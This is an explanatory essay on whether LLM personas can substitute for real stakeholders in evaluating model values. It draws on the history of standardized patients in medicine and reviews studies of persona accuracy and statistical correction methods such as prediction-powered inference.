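# Can role-played personas stand in for real people when evaluating model values?

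## Actors as patients, models as people, and the question of substitution

An LLM persona is a large language model (LLM), the kind of program behind chatbots, that someone has instructed or trained to answer as a described person or as a member of a group. Researchers use personas to fill in surveys, try out products and test other AI systems. According to *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (2026), they have become a common substitute for human input where recruiting real participants is slow or costly. Since the 1960s, medical schools have similarly trained healthy people to play patients, and researchers have studied how well they do it.

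Suppose a developer wants to know whether its chatbot gives advice on end-of-life care that respects the values of elderly religious patients. Recruiting such patients is slow, and many are ill, so the developer has a second model play them. Its instructions describe, say, an 82-year-old widow with failing kidneys who goes to church every day and whose doctors have suggested stopping dialysis. The persona asks the chatbot whether it would be wrong to agree, questions parts of the answer, and then rates the advice for respect towards her faith. A few hundred runs with different personas give the developer a score without involving any real patients.

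This is an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model's values suit the people it affects. Model values are the priorities a model shows in what it says, recommends, refuses and does, such as whether the chatbot treats a longer life as the default aim, or whether it addresses or avoids the religious question. The patients are the stakeholders, the people whom the system affects and whose values the evaluation should reflect. Researchers who replace stakeholders with a model often say they would rather not. *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (2026) describes ratings by lay stakeholders as the ideal, rules them out as too expensive and slow at the scale of its simulation, and fits an LLM to a smaller set of human ratings instead.

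### The programmed patient

UMass Chan Medical School's *Dr. Howard Barrows, MD Introduces World's 1st Standardized Patient* recounts three episodes that led Barrows, a neurologist at the University of Southern California, to the idea of a trained patient. As chief resident in New York, he worked under a physician who watched every medical student carry out an entire patient examination, because nobody else was watching them. Later, while Barrows managed patients for the neurology board examination, one of them complained that a candidate had been hostile and rough. Out of spite, the patient had "fixed" the candidate by moving a neurological sign from one side of his own body to the other. Then, while making films about the neurological examination with an artist's model, Barrows realized that he could teach her to fake neurological signs as that patient had.

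In 1963 the model, Rose McWilliams, met third-year students as "Patty Dugger", a paraplegic woman with multiple sclerosis. McWilliams was healthy, according to Penn Medicine's *Acting Sick*. Barrows took the case from a real patient at Los Angeles County Hospital and coached McWilliams to show paralysed legs, a blind eye, a loss of some kinds of sensation, and an abnormal reflex in both feet. She also learned to imitate the patient's anxiety. After each encounter she filled in a checklist of what the student had done.

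Barrows and his colleague Stephen Abrahamson published the method in 1964 under the title "The Programmed Patient". Medical schools complained to the dean, and one comment read "Hollywood Invades USC Medical School". Barrows replied to each school that complained and enclosed the article. Accounts of the method's origin differ slightly. *Contextualizing the ASPE standards of best practice* (Wallace, Krebsbach and colleagues, 2026) dates it to the 1950s and credits the physician Paula Stillman alongside Barrows. Nearly all US medical schools now employ standardized patients, according to AAMCNews' *Standardized Patients Teach Skills and Empathy*.

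### From a real patient to a script

"Simulated patient" is the broad term for anyone trained to play a patient. A standardized patient is trained to present the same case in the same way to every clinician or student. In *The Association of Standardized Patient Educators (ASPE) Standards of Best Practice (SOBP)*, Lewis, Bohnert and colleagues (2017) tell case writers to consult subject experts, work from authentic problems and avoid stereotyping the people a case represents. The finished case gives the actor a situation and backstory, a medical history, a mood and manner, signs to simulate and cues to react to.

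How much of a patient's role the script specifies depends on its purpose. *The use of simulated patients in medical education* (Cleland, Abe and Rethans, 2009) includes a short role for a hairdresser with red, cracking hands. It gives the symptoms, the creams already tried and a history of mild childhood eczema, which the actor mentions only if the student asks. The actor uses his or her own age, home and family. Research requires tighter scripts. The script for *Comparing the Quality of Direct-to-Consumer Telemedicine*, a Chinese study of online doctors, had a background story, an opening statement, a history of the illness in question-and-answer form, wording for insisting on a diagnosis or prescription if the doctor offered none, and a closing.

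Training then makes the performance repeatable. *A Simulated Patient Protocol for Implementing Evidence-Based Practices in Health Care Delivery* describes the University of Pittsburgh's programme, which begins with 16 hours of general instruction. For a tuberculosis study in Senegal, *Can patients improve the quality of care they receive?*, researchers chose eight healthy but very slim men and rehearsed them for two weeks. *The role of a lifetime in medical education*, in I.M. Matters, gives an example of what can go wrong without such training. An actor playing a widow in her fifties with newly developed diabetes added, unprompted, that she was dating a much younger man and having the time of her life. The conversation invited questions about her sexual history, and the student never got to show any knowledge of diabetes.

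Simulated patients have three main uses. In teaching, the actor can tell the student afterwards how the conversation felt to the patient. In examinations, every candidate should face the same patient, and the San Diego Reader described a midterm in which three actors played one person, taken from a real case. The third use is the unannounced standardized patient, an actor who visits a working clinic without the clinician knowing which visitor is the actor. Zabar, Hanley and colleagues (2014), in *Unannounced standardized patients*, sent actors on 60 such visits to a city primary care clinic. Medical assistants confirmed the patient's identity in three of the visits, and the actors never saw a medical assistant wash their hands. Staff would probably have done better if they had known they were being watched.

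### How an LLM persona is made

A persona's maker also starts from a description of a person, but it can be very thin. In *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (2026), the barest persona is four lines of text giving sex, age, education and income. For a fuller version, the researchers told a model to act as a creative writer and turn the same facts into a biography of 120 to 150 words, with a name, hobbies, a most memorable experience and a goal in life. The result looks more like a person, but the model invented everything in it beyond the four facts.

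Other methods build personas from more of what real people have said or done. *Whose Personae?* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 63 papers on personas. Besides demographic descriptions, it found personas based on stated preferences ("I love to go to Disney World"), real conversations, and survey data. Each survey-based persona is meant to reproduce one respondent's choices. *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation* (2026) infers written profiles from records of behaviour, then checks their combined answers against those of a demographic group, not against individuals.

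An interview gives a model much more information about a person. Park and colleagues (2024) interviewed real individuals for two hours each and built personas that closely reproduced their survey answers. *Anamnesis* (2026) points out that such interviews are expensive to collect, and offers a cheaper stock of 34,907 life stories, which its software matches to the demographics a researcher wants. Finally, researchers can change the model instead of the prompt. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) lists fine-tuning alongside prompting and interviews. In fine-tuning, researchers train an existing model further on large-scale survey data until it predicts how people answer.

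Actors' briefs have gaps too, and the actor playing the hairdresser fills them from a real life, although not the patient's. A model fills a persona's gaps with patterns it absorbed in training, and the developer usually cannot tell whose views those patterns reflect. Of the 63 papers that Batzner and colleagues reviewed, only 35% discussed whether their personas were representative. Twenty-seven aimed at an undifferentiated "general population", 12 gave personas a religion, and three dealt with healthcare populations.

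### Presenting a person and judging for one

The widow in the end-of-life test presents a patient to the chatbot and afterwards judges its advice. McWilliams did both when she played Patty Dugger and then filled in the checklist, and medical educators have since learned to train people for each task separately. Zabar and colleagues gave their actors four hours of training on the portrayal and another three on the rating form. Cleland and colleagues also distinguish recording what a student did from judging whether the student is competent. They call judging competence a much more complex task because the actor must know what standard to expect. In the Scottish examinations they describe, the actor's own impression typically counts for about 5% of the score.

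In tests of AI systems, a simulated user takes the actor's role. This is a persona that converses with the system being tested, and some of its behavior may be fixed before the conversation starts. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) observes that when willingness is a fixed input, the simulated user cannot decline its assigned goal the way a real customer can.

A model can judge on people's behalf without holding a conversation. In *SEED-SET* (2026), an LLM chooses between pairs of scenarios for stakeholders, using criteria they specified. In *Who Sees the Risk?* (2025), a model assesses an AI assistant that determines whether someone needs surgery. It lists stakeholders, including doctors and patients, and then assesses the risks as each of them might. A persona's skill at conversation could differ from its skill at judging. It might ask the widow's question convincingly and then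 approve an answer that a real widow would find insulting.

Wallace and colleagues, elected leaders of the standardized patient educators' association, hold that the person who experienced something should have the most say in describing it. An actor was at least in the room, and can honestly report that the student's hands were rough or the tone was curt. By the same principle, patients who have received advice on dying have the best claim to judge it.

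### Three comparisons

Whether a role-player is "accurate" depends on what one holds the performance up against.

| Comparison | General question | In the end-of-life test |
|---|---|---|
| Player against script (script accuracy) | Does the player present the prescribed features correctly? | Does the persona remain a churchgoing widow of 82 on dialysis? |
| Performance against real person (resemblance) | Do the player's behaviour and answers match those of the person or group portrayed? | Do real patients like her raise the same worries, and give up or push back at the same points? |
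| Player's judgement against the person's own | Does the player rate the system as that person would? | Would such patients also call the advice respectful? |

A good result on one of these does not imply a good result on the others. For *GPAgentBench-2K* (2026), a test of LLMs in the role of general practitioner, two senior physicians compared 32 conversations with the medical records the simulated patients were based on. They checked whether each patient turn agreed with the record and whether the patient behaved as the persona settings required, for instance by giving vague answers. This audit checked how accurately the simulated patients followed their scripts, but it did not test whether real patients are vague in that way.

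Plausibility is also a poor guide to whether a persona resembles real people. *The Average Patient* (2026) reports that evaluations of simulated mental-health patients rely mainly on experts judging whether a transcript looks right, and do not compare the answers with those of real respondents item by item. An expert can find a simulated depressed patient convincing because it fits the expert's idea of depression. Studies of actors have mostly measured how accurately they follow a script, while much of the work on personas measures how well the personas' survey answers match those of real groups, so the two bodies of evidence are hard to compare.

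### A known script and unknown values

The analogy between actors and personas is weakest in what researchers know beforehand. When an actor reports crushing chest pain, the researchers know that the "patient" has angina because they wrote the case, so they can tell that a doctor who prescribes antibiotics and sends him home has managed him incorrectly. *Use of standardised patients for healthcare quality research* (Kwan, Daniels and colleagues, 2019) counts this among the method's advantages over watching real consultations, where the observer cannot be sure what the patient has. Researchers who use personas to evaluate model values have no such answer key, because they are still trying to learn what stakeholders value.

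If the developer writes into the prompt that the widow believes stopping dialysis is a sin, the test shows whether the chatbot respects that belief, but not how many elderly religious patients hold it. If the developer leaves the belief out, the persona model supplies one, and the score compares one model's advice with another model's guess about religious people. The same limit applies to actors. AAMCNews describes a student who had never heard of Ramadan until he met an actor playing a Muslim patient who was trying to control her low blood sugar during the fast. The lesson was useful, but he could not learn from it how many Muslim patients would break the fast on medical advice.

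Das, Daniels and colleagues (2022), who are among the people who know the method best, go further in *Simulated patients and their reality* and reject the idea that actors are direct substitutes for real patients. One reason is that actors know which disease they are presenting and real patients do not. In their view, actors let researchers answer if-then questions, such as what a doctor does if a patient reports a cough that has lasted four weeks. Researchers cannot use the method to judge how plausible the "if" is, and they write that the method "collapses" where the patient has to make a key decision.

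End-of-life care consists largely of such decisions. A persona can still test how a chatbot responds to a given statement, such as whether it listens or argues when a patient says that her faith forbids stopping treatment. For that test, the persona mainly has to keep to its script. The success of actors in clinics is little evidence that personas can also show what patients like the widow want, or whether they would feel respected.

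*Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (2026) notes that attempts to check a model against a person assume that people have settled views, when their views may be changeable. For example, a patient may not know what she thinks about stopping dialysis until she has talked it over with her daughter and her priest.

There are three views on whether personas can substitute for real people in an evaluation. On the replacement view, they can if they are built from good enough data. On the correction view, personas may supply most of the answers if a calibration sample of real people's answers is used to measure and correct the personas' error. On the representation view, personas cannot speak for stakeholders at all, because simulating people risks creating an illusion of their involvement while silencing them, an objection that *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* takes from Agnew and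 colleagues (2024).

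## The case that personas can replace people in evaluation

A developer may change a chatbot dozens of times before release, and any change could affect how it answers a user such as a churchgoing widow. Supporters of replacing people with personas argue that human panels are too slow to recruit, too expensive and too small to keep up with these changes. For the PRISM dataset, 1,500 people from 75 countries rated chatbots' answers. *PERSONA* (Castricato, Lile and colleagues, 2024) argues that researchers cannot easily test a new model under the same conditions, because the ratings came from real people.

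Going back to the same people is possible but awkward. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) did so after two years, and 530 of the participants tried four models in sessions averaging 52 minutes. At £12 an hour, that comes to about £5,500 in pay, a small sum for an AI company. But the panel had shrunk to about a third of its original size, and testing a fifth model would mean calling everyone back again.

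Personas remove most of these obstacles. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) criticizes the method but acknowledges that a model does not tire, and that researchers can survey it repeatedly and put it through harmful scenarios without hurting anyone. For example, a thorough test of end-of-life advice has to include bad advice, which nobody would want to show to dying patients. Personas are also cheap. *Prompts to Proxies* (Wang, Khoo and Wang, 2025) estimated the answers to US opinion surveys for about 80 cents per survey, although the method needed real answers to some of each survey's questions to weight the personas.

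Developers can also use personas to cover rare groups. A national panel of a thousand adults may not include an 82-year-old widow on dialysis, but a developer can generate as many such personas as a test needs. According to *Can we simulate the world?*, MatrAIx, a project from Harvard and MIT, has 8.3 billion persona records.

### Silicon samples

*Out of One, Many* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2022), by a team of political and computer scientists, is the best-known early test of the method. It used GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. Argyle and colleagues argued that GPT-3 had many biases, which matched those of different groups of people, rather than the single fault of the whole model that critics usually described. They also argued that the right prompt could bring out the bias a researcher wanted. For each participant in several real surveys, they wrote a short first-person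 backstory ("Politically, I am a strong Republican. Racially, I am white. I am male.") and had GPT-3 continue it. They called the result a silicon sample.

People who write on the internet are not a representative sample of voters, so Argyle and colleagues take their backstories from a representative survey. Let B be a backstory and V a vote. Without this correction, GPT-3's estimate of the overall vote would be the sum of P(V | B) × P(B) over all backstories, where P(B) reflects whoever wrote its training text. The survey replaces the model's P(B) with the population's, so GPT-3 only has to predict how people of a given background vote, which is P(V | B).

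"Out of One, Many" had GPT-3 role-play respondents to the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey of voters. GPT-3 gave Donald Trump 43.2% of the two-party vote in 2016, against 47.7% among the real respondents. In 2020 it gave him 47.2%, against 41.2%. The correlation between simulated and reported votes was 0.90 in 2012, 0.92 in 2016 and 0.94 in 2020, an election held after GPT-3's training text ended in 2019.

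These correlations are less impressive than they look because the backstories included each respondent's party and ideology, which make a strong Republican's vote easy to guess. Among independents, whose party gave no hint, the correlation was 0.31 in 2012 and 0.02 in 2020. GPT-3 matched 53% of independents' votes in 2020, little better than chance. Argyle and colleagues fairly reply that political scientists also find independents hard to predict, but a developer most needs to hear from the stakeholders whose views do not follow from their descriptions.

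Argyle and colleagues suggested that, once researchers had checked a model on a given topic, they could use silicon samples before collecting human data or where none existed. One of their three studies cost $29 to run on GPT-3. They did not claim that GPT-3 could simulate a particular individual.

### Scoring a persona against a person's own consistency

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, tried to simulate individuals. An AI interviewer talked with 1,052 US adults for about two hours each about their lives and opinions. The researchers put each transcript into a model's prompt and had the model answer as that person on the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. The participants took the survey themselves twice, two weeks apart.

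The second round was needed because people do not answer consistently, and a persona cannot fairly be expected to match a person better than she matches herself. Normalised accuracy is therefore the persona's rate of agreement with the person, divided by the person's rate of agreement with herself. Suppose the widow answers 100 questions, and two weeks later gives the same answer to 80 of them. If her persona matches 68 of her first answers, its raw accuracy is 68% and its normalised accuracy is 68/80, or 85%.

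That was also the headline figure in Stanford HAI's *AI Agents Simulate 1,052 Individuals’ Personalities with Impressive Accuracy* (2025), and it is easy to misread. In the example, the persona is wrong 32 times. The widow's own inconsistency can explain at most 20 of those errors, so on at least 12 questions the persona contradicts an answer she gave both times.

In November 2026, Park and colleagues published a revised analysis using a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. The participants' agreement with themselves was 79.5%, and dividing by that figure gives the right-hand column.

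| What the persona's prompt contained | Raw accuracy | Normalised accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Demographics only | 60.4% | 76% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Survey answers | 69.3% | 87% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |

A smaller model fine-tuned on other participants' interviews and answers did better still, at 75.2%, or 95% after normalising. But a persona given only a few demographic facts (top row) already scores 76%, so most of a score in the eighties or nineties does not come from knowing the person. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) puts the interview's contribution in the original analysis at about 15 points. It calls the study the strongest evidence that personas resemble particular people, but notes that matching questionnaire answers is only a narrow part of such resemblance.

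Peng and colleagues had two complaints about the original study. The data were not public, so outsiders could not tell how far the interviews had covered the survey's questions. Park's team had also calculated correlations across questions for each person, which raises a persona's score for giving generally popular answers. Peng and colleagues instead calculated correlations across people for each question, using personas built from more than 500 answers per person, and found an average of about 0.20. Average accuracy, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.748, compared with 0.734 for a model given no information about the person.

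Park and colleagues addressed part of this in their revised analysis. They removed 27 survey questions that resembled interview questions, and they now share de-identified survey answers with academic researchers. They also compared each persona with a simulation that had no information about the person. Personas built from demographics agreed with that generic simulation more often than with the real person (75% against 61%). Personas prompted with interviews and survey answers agreed with the real person more often (73%) than with the generic simulation (64%). Rich data about a person therefore helps a model capture something individual. It did not help in economic games with real money at stake, where none of the prompted personas predicted people's choices better than the average choice did. This is worrying for anyone who wants to simulate decisions with serious consequences, such as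 stopping dialysis.

Results elsewhere are mixed. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) describes a study of 57 surveys about personal-care products, in which simulated shoppers reproduced people's product rankings at about 90% of human retest reliability. It also cites a review of 25 studies in which some simulations distorted the groups they portrayed. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, object that such accuracy does not show how many human answers a researcher could do without.

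Park told Stanford HAI that he expects such personas to "power a lot of future policymaking and science". Three of the study's authors have founded Simile, a company that develops them. However, the revised paper states that its findings "do not establish that simulated observations can, or should, replace human observations".

### Personas as judges of model answers

In an evaluation of model values, a persona has to judge what a model says rather than answer a survey. Castricato and colleagues built PERSONA for this purpose. They started with census survey records of real Americans and had GPT-4 discard the roughly 8.5% whose traits made no sense together. They gave each remaining profile a personality, based on published frequencies of the five main personality traits, and added values and quirks from a list they had compiled. GPT-4 then wrote the open-ended parts, such as lifestyle. This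 produced 1,586 personas.

Castricato and colleagues used 3,868 questions from PRISM that GPT-4 had classed as controversial. GPT-4 first answered each question without seeing a profile, then rewrote its answer to suit the values of the person in a given profile. The dataset records the rewritten answer as the one the persona prefers. It has 200 such pairs of answers for each persona, or 317,200 in all. As a check, GPT-4 played the persona and chose between the two answers, and it picked the rewritten one 96% of the time. But GPT-4 had also written both answers and part of the profile, so the 96% mostly shows that it is consistent in its judgments of what such a person would like.

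As a check with humans, Castricato and colleagues also recruited 80 online workers and assigned four to each of 20 personas. Each worker read a profile, imitated that person and judged answers to ten questions. The researchers measured GPT-4's agreement with the workers using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. They reported values mostly between 0.6 and 0.8.

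That is substantial agreement, but the workers were playing a part, as GPT-4 was, and did not fit the profiles themselves. If the workers and GPT-4 share a mistaken idea of what elderly churchgoers want, they will agree and both be wrong. Castricato and colleagues acknowledge that the labels may not mimic real preferences perfectly.

PRISM-X compared simulated users with real people. Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4o play each returning participant, using the person's demographics and written statements, and rank the same four models. The simulated users' overall scores for the models correlated with the human scores at 0.98 to 0.99, but the simulated users were much worse at predicting individual preferences. They identified a participant's favourite model 40% of the time after reading that person's conversations, and 32% of the time after having their own conversations. Guessing would give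 25%, while people's own ratings and rankings agreed on a favourite 68.8% of the time.

Supporters of replacing people with personas can fairly say that the overall ranking matters most, since a developer has to choose one version for everybody. However, a correlation across only four models is weak evidence, and the simulated users who read the human conversations put the top two models in the wrong order. An overall ranking can also be right while the ranking for a small group, such as elderly religious patients, is wrong.

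### Replacing people as a change of population

Kang (2026) argues in *LLM Personas as a Substitute for Field Experiments in Method Benchmarking* that persona scores do not have to match human scores at all. Kang studies how to test methods, meaning procedures that produce something and improve it through feedback, such as a program that repeatedly rewrites a chatbot's instructions. In each round the method submits a version, a panel judges it, and the method receives a score.

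Kang proves that replacing people with personas is equivalent to changing the population on the panel if and only if two conditions hold. The first, aggregate-only observation, is that the method receives only the final score, not the individual judgements or who made them. The second, method-blind evaluation, is that the chance of any given score depends only on the submission, not on which method produced it.

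Q(o | w) is the probability that a submission w receives the score o. Under the two conditions, the panel affects the method only through Q. The method picks a submission based on its past scores, receives a new score drawn from Q, and repeats. If the organisers replace a panel of New Yorkers with one from Jakarta, the rules stay the same and only Q changes. The same is true if they replace the New Yorkers with personas, so the method receives no information that could distinguish the two cases. The argument fails without the conditions, because a method that sees individual votes can learn to suit particular panel members, and judges who know where a text came from may mark it up or down for that reason.

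Kang then asks how many ratings a useful comparison needs. Suppose two versions of the chatbot differ by 2 points out of 100, and individual ratings have a standard deviation of 20. The information in each rating, κ, is the squared difference divided by twice the variance, which here is 2² / (2 × 20²) = 0.005. Kang shows that (2/κ) × ln(1/δ) ratings of each version are enough to keep the risk of ranking them wrongly below δ. About 1,200 ratings per version are therefore enough for a 5% risk. A developer can generate that many with personas, but would struggle to find 1,200 elderly religious patients on dialysis.

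The proof shows that personas can serve as a population, but not that they share the values of the population the developer cares about. Kang says plainly that the two populations' scores need not agree. For example, a panel that always prefers the longer answer could meet both conditions by keeping individual votes private and ignoring where a text came from. It would also separate most versions of a chatbot very efficiently. But its scores would not measure whether dying patients feel respected, and enlarging the panel would only measure its preference for long answers more precisely.

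How much this matters depends on the purpose of the test. *TextBO* (2025), which Kang wrote with Yoganarasimhan, uses the theorem to justify comparing optimisation methods on simulated preferences, and concedes that these may not reflect true human preferences. That matters little if the aim is to find out which method learns best from an audience. But a developer evaluating a model's values needs to know what one particular audience thinks. Developers will also often want to read the personas' complaints and use them to fix the chatbot, which violates the first condition.

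### The precedent in medicine

Defenders of replacement can also point out that medical schools already grade students partly on their meetings with actors who play patients. If actors are good enough for that, the argument goes, personas should be good enough to help choose between two versions of a chatbot.

Medical schools' use of actors to play patients is a precedent for using personas, and researchers have compared actors with real patients directly. But medical schools limit what the actors do. They write the case and set the standard themselves, and in the Scottish examinations the actor's own impression counts for little. In PERSONA, by contrast, GPT-4 helped write the personas, wrote the answers and decided which answer each persona would prefer.

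## The case for personas corrected by a human sample

A developer can use persona answers without trusting them if it also asks a calibration sample of real people some of the same questions. This correction view treats a persona's answer like a reading from a bathroom scale that runs three kilograms heavy, which is still useful to anyone who knows the size of the error. Broska, Howes and van Loon (2025), in *The Mixed Subjects Design*, call a model's predictions "potentially informative observations" and keep human subjects as the gold standard.

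### Why resemblance is not enough

In *This human study did not involve human subjects*, Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) set out the argument for correction and distinguish it from what they call heuristic validation. In heuristic validation, researchers show that a model's answers resemble people's in one setting, then rely on the model alone in a related one, much as Argyle's team proposed for silicon samples. Correction uses statistical calibration, in which researchers collect human answers within the study and use them to adjust its result.

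Hullman and colleagues argue that a good match in one setting does not justify relying on the model in the next, partly because the model may have seen the first study, or its results, in its training text. Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2025), in *Large Language Models*, therefore require "no training leakage", meaning no overlap between the training text and the researcher's sample. Outsiders can seldom check this because developers of the largest commercial models rarely publish their training data.

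The other reason is that small errors can correlate with what a researcher wants to study. Suppose personas overstate religious patients' approval of a chatbot's advice by five points and understate everyone else's by five. If the two groups are equally large, the overall average is right, but the gap between them is wrong by ten points. Hullman and colleagues cite a simulation in which a model labelled 90% of cases correctly. A regression using those labels was still off by about 30%, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time. Researchers could rule out such errors only if they knew how people answer, and then they would not need the personas.

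Generating more personas makes matters worse. *Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data* (Hou and Wang, 2026) describes a case in which 45% of people would say yes but the model says yes 50% of the time. A nominal 95% confidence interval contains the true figure 81% of the time with 100 simulated answers, but only 11% of the time with 1,000, because the interval narrows around the wrong number.

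Hullman and colleagues think uncorrected personas, checked by heuristic validation, can support exploratory work, in which researchers look for ideas worth testing, but that confirmatory work, in which they test a claim, needs calibration. A developer could reasonably use personas alone to find confusing questions or to decide which of 30 chatbot versions to show to patients, but not to announce that most patients approve of the final version.

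Personas can mislead even in exploratory use. Hullman and colleagues describe a replication of 156 psychology and management experiments in which models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects, but also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in people. A developer who screens versions with personas should therefore expect many false positives. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), a comparison of 37 models, likewise accepts models for finding the likely direction of an effect in a pilot study, but not for replacing a human sample.

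### Measuring the error and removing it

Prediction-powered inference is the best-known method of calibration. It combines many cheap predictions with a few real observations. For an average, such as the share of patients who approve of a chatbot's answer, the formula is:

estimate = (1/N) Σ f(x̃ⱼ) + (1/n) Σ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ))

The first sum runs over N cases rated only by a persona. Here x̃ⱼ describes the person and the chatbot answer to be rated in case j, and f(x̃ⱼ) is the persona's rating. The second sum runs over n cases rated by both a real person and a persona built from the same description, xᵢ. The person's rating is yᵢ and the persona's is f(xᵢ). Approval counts as 1 and disapproval as 0. The first term is the personas' average rating, and the second is the average difference between people's ratings and those of their personas.

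Suppose a developer builds 10,000 personas from descriptions of dialysis patients, and the personas approve of the chatbot's answer 70% of the time. The developer also recruits 200 real patients to rate the same answer and builds a persona for each. These 200 personas approve 68% of the time, but the patients approve only 55%, so the personas overstate approval by 13 points. Subtracting 13 points from the original 70% gives a corrected estimate of 57%.

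The formula adds two points to the patients' own 55% because the 200 paired personas were slightly less favourable than the 10,000 (68% against 70%), which suggests that the developer happened to recruit a slightly more critical group than average. The personas' general level of approval cancels out. If every persona became ten points more generous, the two averages would be 80% and 78%, and the estimate would still be 57%.

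The correction requires that the paired and unpaired cases come from the same population, and that nobody trained the model on those cases. The developer must also use the same model and prompt throughout, and there must be enough paired cases to measure the error reliably. If these conditions hold, the method gives a valid confidence interval however bad the personas are, and bad personas only make the interval wider.

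### How many people the personas are worth

The two-point adjustment makes sense only if personas tend to approve when their human counterparts do. If the two are unrelated, a difference between groups of personas reveals nothing about the patients, and the correction adds noise. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, solve this by giving the personas an adjustable weight, λ:

estimate = ȳ + λ (f̄_N − f̄_n)

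In this version ȳ is the average human answer, f̄_N is the personas' average answer over the N persona-only cases, and f̄_n is their average over the paired cases. With λ = 0 the developer ignores the personas and reports 55%. With λ = 1 the formula matches the earlier one and gives 57%. When N is very large, the best λ is the covariance of human and persona answers divided by the variance of the persona answers. This is the slope of the line that best predicts a person's answer from the persona's.

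With the best weight, the precision gained from the personas depends on r, the correlation between persona and human answers. An average of n human answers has variance Var(y)/n. After the correction, each paired case contributes y − λf, whose variance is Var(y) − 2λCov(y, f) + λ²Var(f). The best λ reduces this to Var(y)(1 − r²). The corrected estimate is then as precise as an average of n/(1 − r²) human answers without personas, and this number is the effective human sample.

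| Correlation r | What 200 people are worth | Margin of error, compared with people alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 208 people | 98% as wide |
| 0.6 | 312 people | 80% as wide |
| 0.8 | 556 people | 60% as wide |

The correlation of 0.8 in the bottom row is impossible in the worked example. If personas approve 68% of the time and people 55%, some people must disagree with their personas, and the correlation cannot exceed about 0.76. Reaching 0.8 would require graded ratings, say from 1 to 10. The top row is closer to the average correlation of about 0.20 that Peng's team found between people and their personas. In that row, thousands of personas improve the estimate as much as eight extra patients would.

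The weight matters most when the personas are poor. At r = 0.2, the best λ in the example is about 0.21, and the estimate is 55.4%. If the developer used the simple formula instead, its 200 patients would give an estimate only as precise as one from about 133 patients without personas. With these approval rates, the simple formula is more precise than ignoring the personas only when r is above about 0.47.

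Adding more personas to an already large number helps little. In Hou and Wang's example, with a correlation of 0.6, 100 people and 900 further personas are equivalent to about 148 people. An unlimited number of personas would raise that to only 156. Asking the same persona again does not count as adding a persona, because the formula requires new descriptions drawn from the population.

The developer therefore needs personas that differ from one another in the way that patients do, and accuracy is the wrong measure of their usefulness here. Ye and Yoganarasimhan (2026) point out in *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* that a model predicting the same answer for every respondent, close to the true average, would look accurate but contribute nothing to a corrected estimate. A model that was wrong by the same amount for everyone would be easy to correct.

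### Gains in real surveys

*Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (Krsteski, Russo and colleagues, 2025) tested the method on three questions from two large US surveys, using 100 human answers for each correction. The questions asked what people had eaten the day before, how their standard of living compared with their parents', and whether Supreme Court justices kept politics out of their decisions. Personas based on people's past answers missed the true averages by about 51% before correction and about 5% afterwards.

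Most of that improvement comes from the 100 people, whose answers have no systematic error to begin with. The personas added only a little precision. With the tuned weight, 100 people plus the personas gave as precise an estimate as about 114 people alone on the food question, 106 on living standards and 101 on the Supreme Court. A gain of 14% corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.35 between persona and human answers. Without tuning, adding these personas cut the effective sample by 36% on average. Krsteski and colleagues also compared ways to divide a fixed number of human answers between fine-tuning the model and correcting its estimates, and found that most should go to the correction.

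Broska and colleagues got a similar result on moral dilemmas, which are closer to the evaluation of model values. Adding 100,000 predicted decisions to their 10,000 human ones raised the effective sample size to at most 11,275, according to Hullman and colleagues.

Ye and Yoganarasimhan found that the best weight on the model was zero for 26 of 68 questions in a study of behavioural economics, and for 40 of 133 in a large election survey. On those questions the developer would do just as well without the personas. Vote choice, Ukraine and Gaza were among the hard topics, because the model often gave nearly the same answer for everyone. If patients disagree about stopping dialysis the way voters disagree about Gaza, personas may help least on the questions where the developer most needs them.

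Ye and Yoganarasimhan gained more from the personas by using them to decide how many people should answer each question. If all questions cost the same and matter equally, they make the number of people proportional to the square root of the variance that the personas leave unexplained. A question with four times as much unexplained variance gets twice as many people. They used earlier surveys to predict which new questions would have high unexplained variance. Together, the correction and the reallocation reduced the number of human answers needed by about a tenth, compared with an equal split without personas. With an equal split, the correction alone reduced the average squared error by just 3.6% in one dataset and 1.5% in the other.

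The models in these tests are now well behind the best. Krsteski's team used small ones, and the two datasets in Ye and Yoganarasimhan's study came from GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Newer models may produce higher correlations, but Hullman and colleagues expect a limit because people give different answers to the same question on different days. A conventional statistical model can also supply the prediction. On the score used in *Plausible but Not Valid*, one fitted to other respondents reached 0.82, while the best model reached 0.81. A developer should check whether a simple regression on age, religion and diagnosis would predict as well as personas do.

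### Where the correction stops

The 13-point correction in the example applies to patients like those in the sample, rating that particular chatbot answer. If the developer rewrites the answer to mention the patient's priest, personas may like the change more than patients do, in which case the old correction would be wrong. Hou and Wang make the same point about surveys, where a correction calculated for one outcome is not generally guaranteed to work for another.

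Correcting the average also doesn't guarantee correct figures for the groups within it, especially small ones. Suppose ten of the 200 patients are elderly and very religious. Personas overstate approval by 51 points for these ten and by 11 points for the other 190, so the average error is still 13 points. If 70% of the elderly religious personas approve, subtracting 13 gives 57%, but the true figure is 19%. The developer could calculate a separate correction from the ten patients, but its margin of error would be roughly 25 points either way. To match the precision of the overall estimate, the developer would need about 200 people from this group, or about 2,000 people in total to do the same for ten groups.

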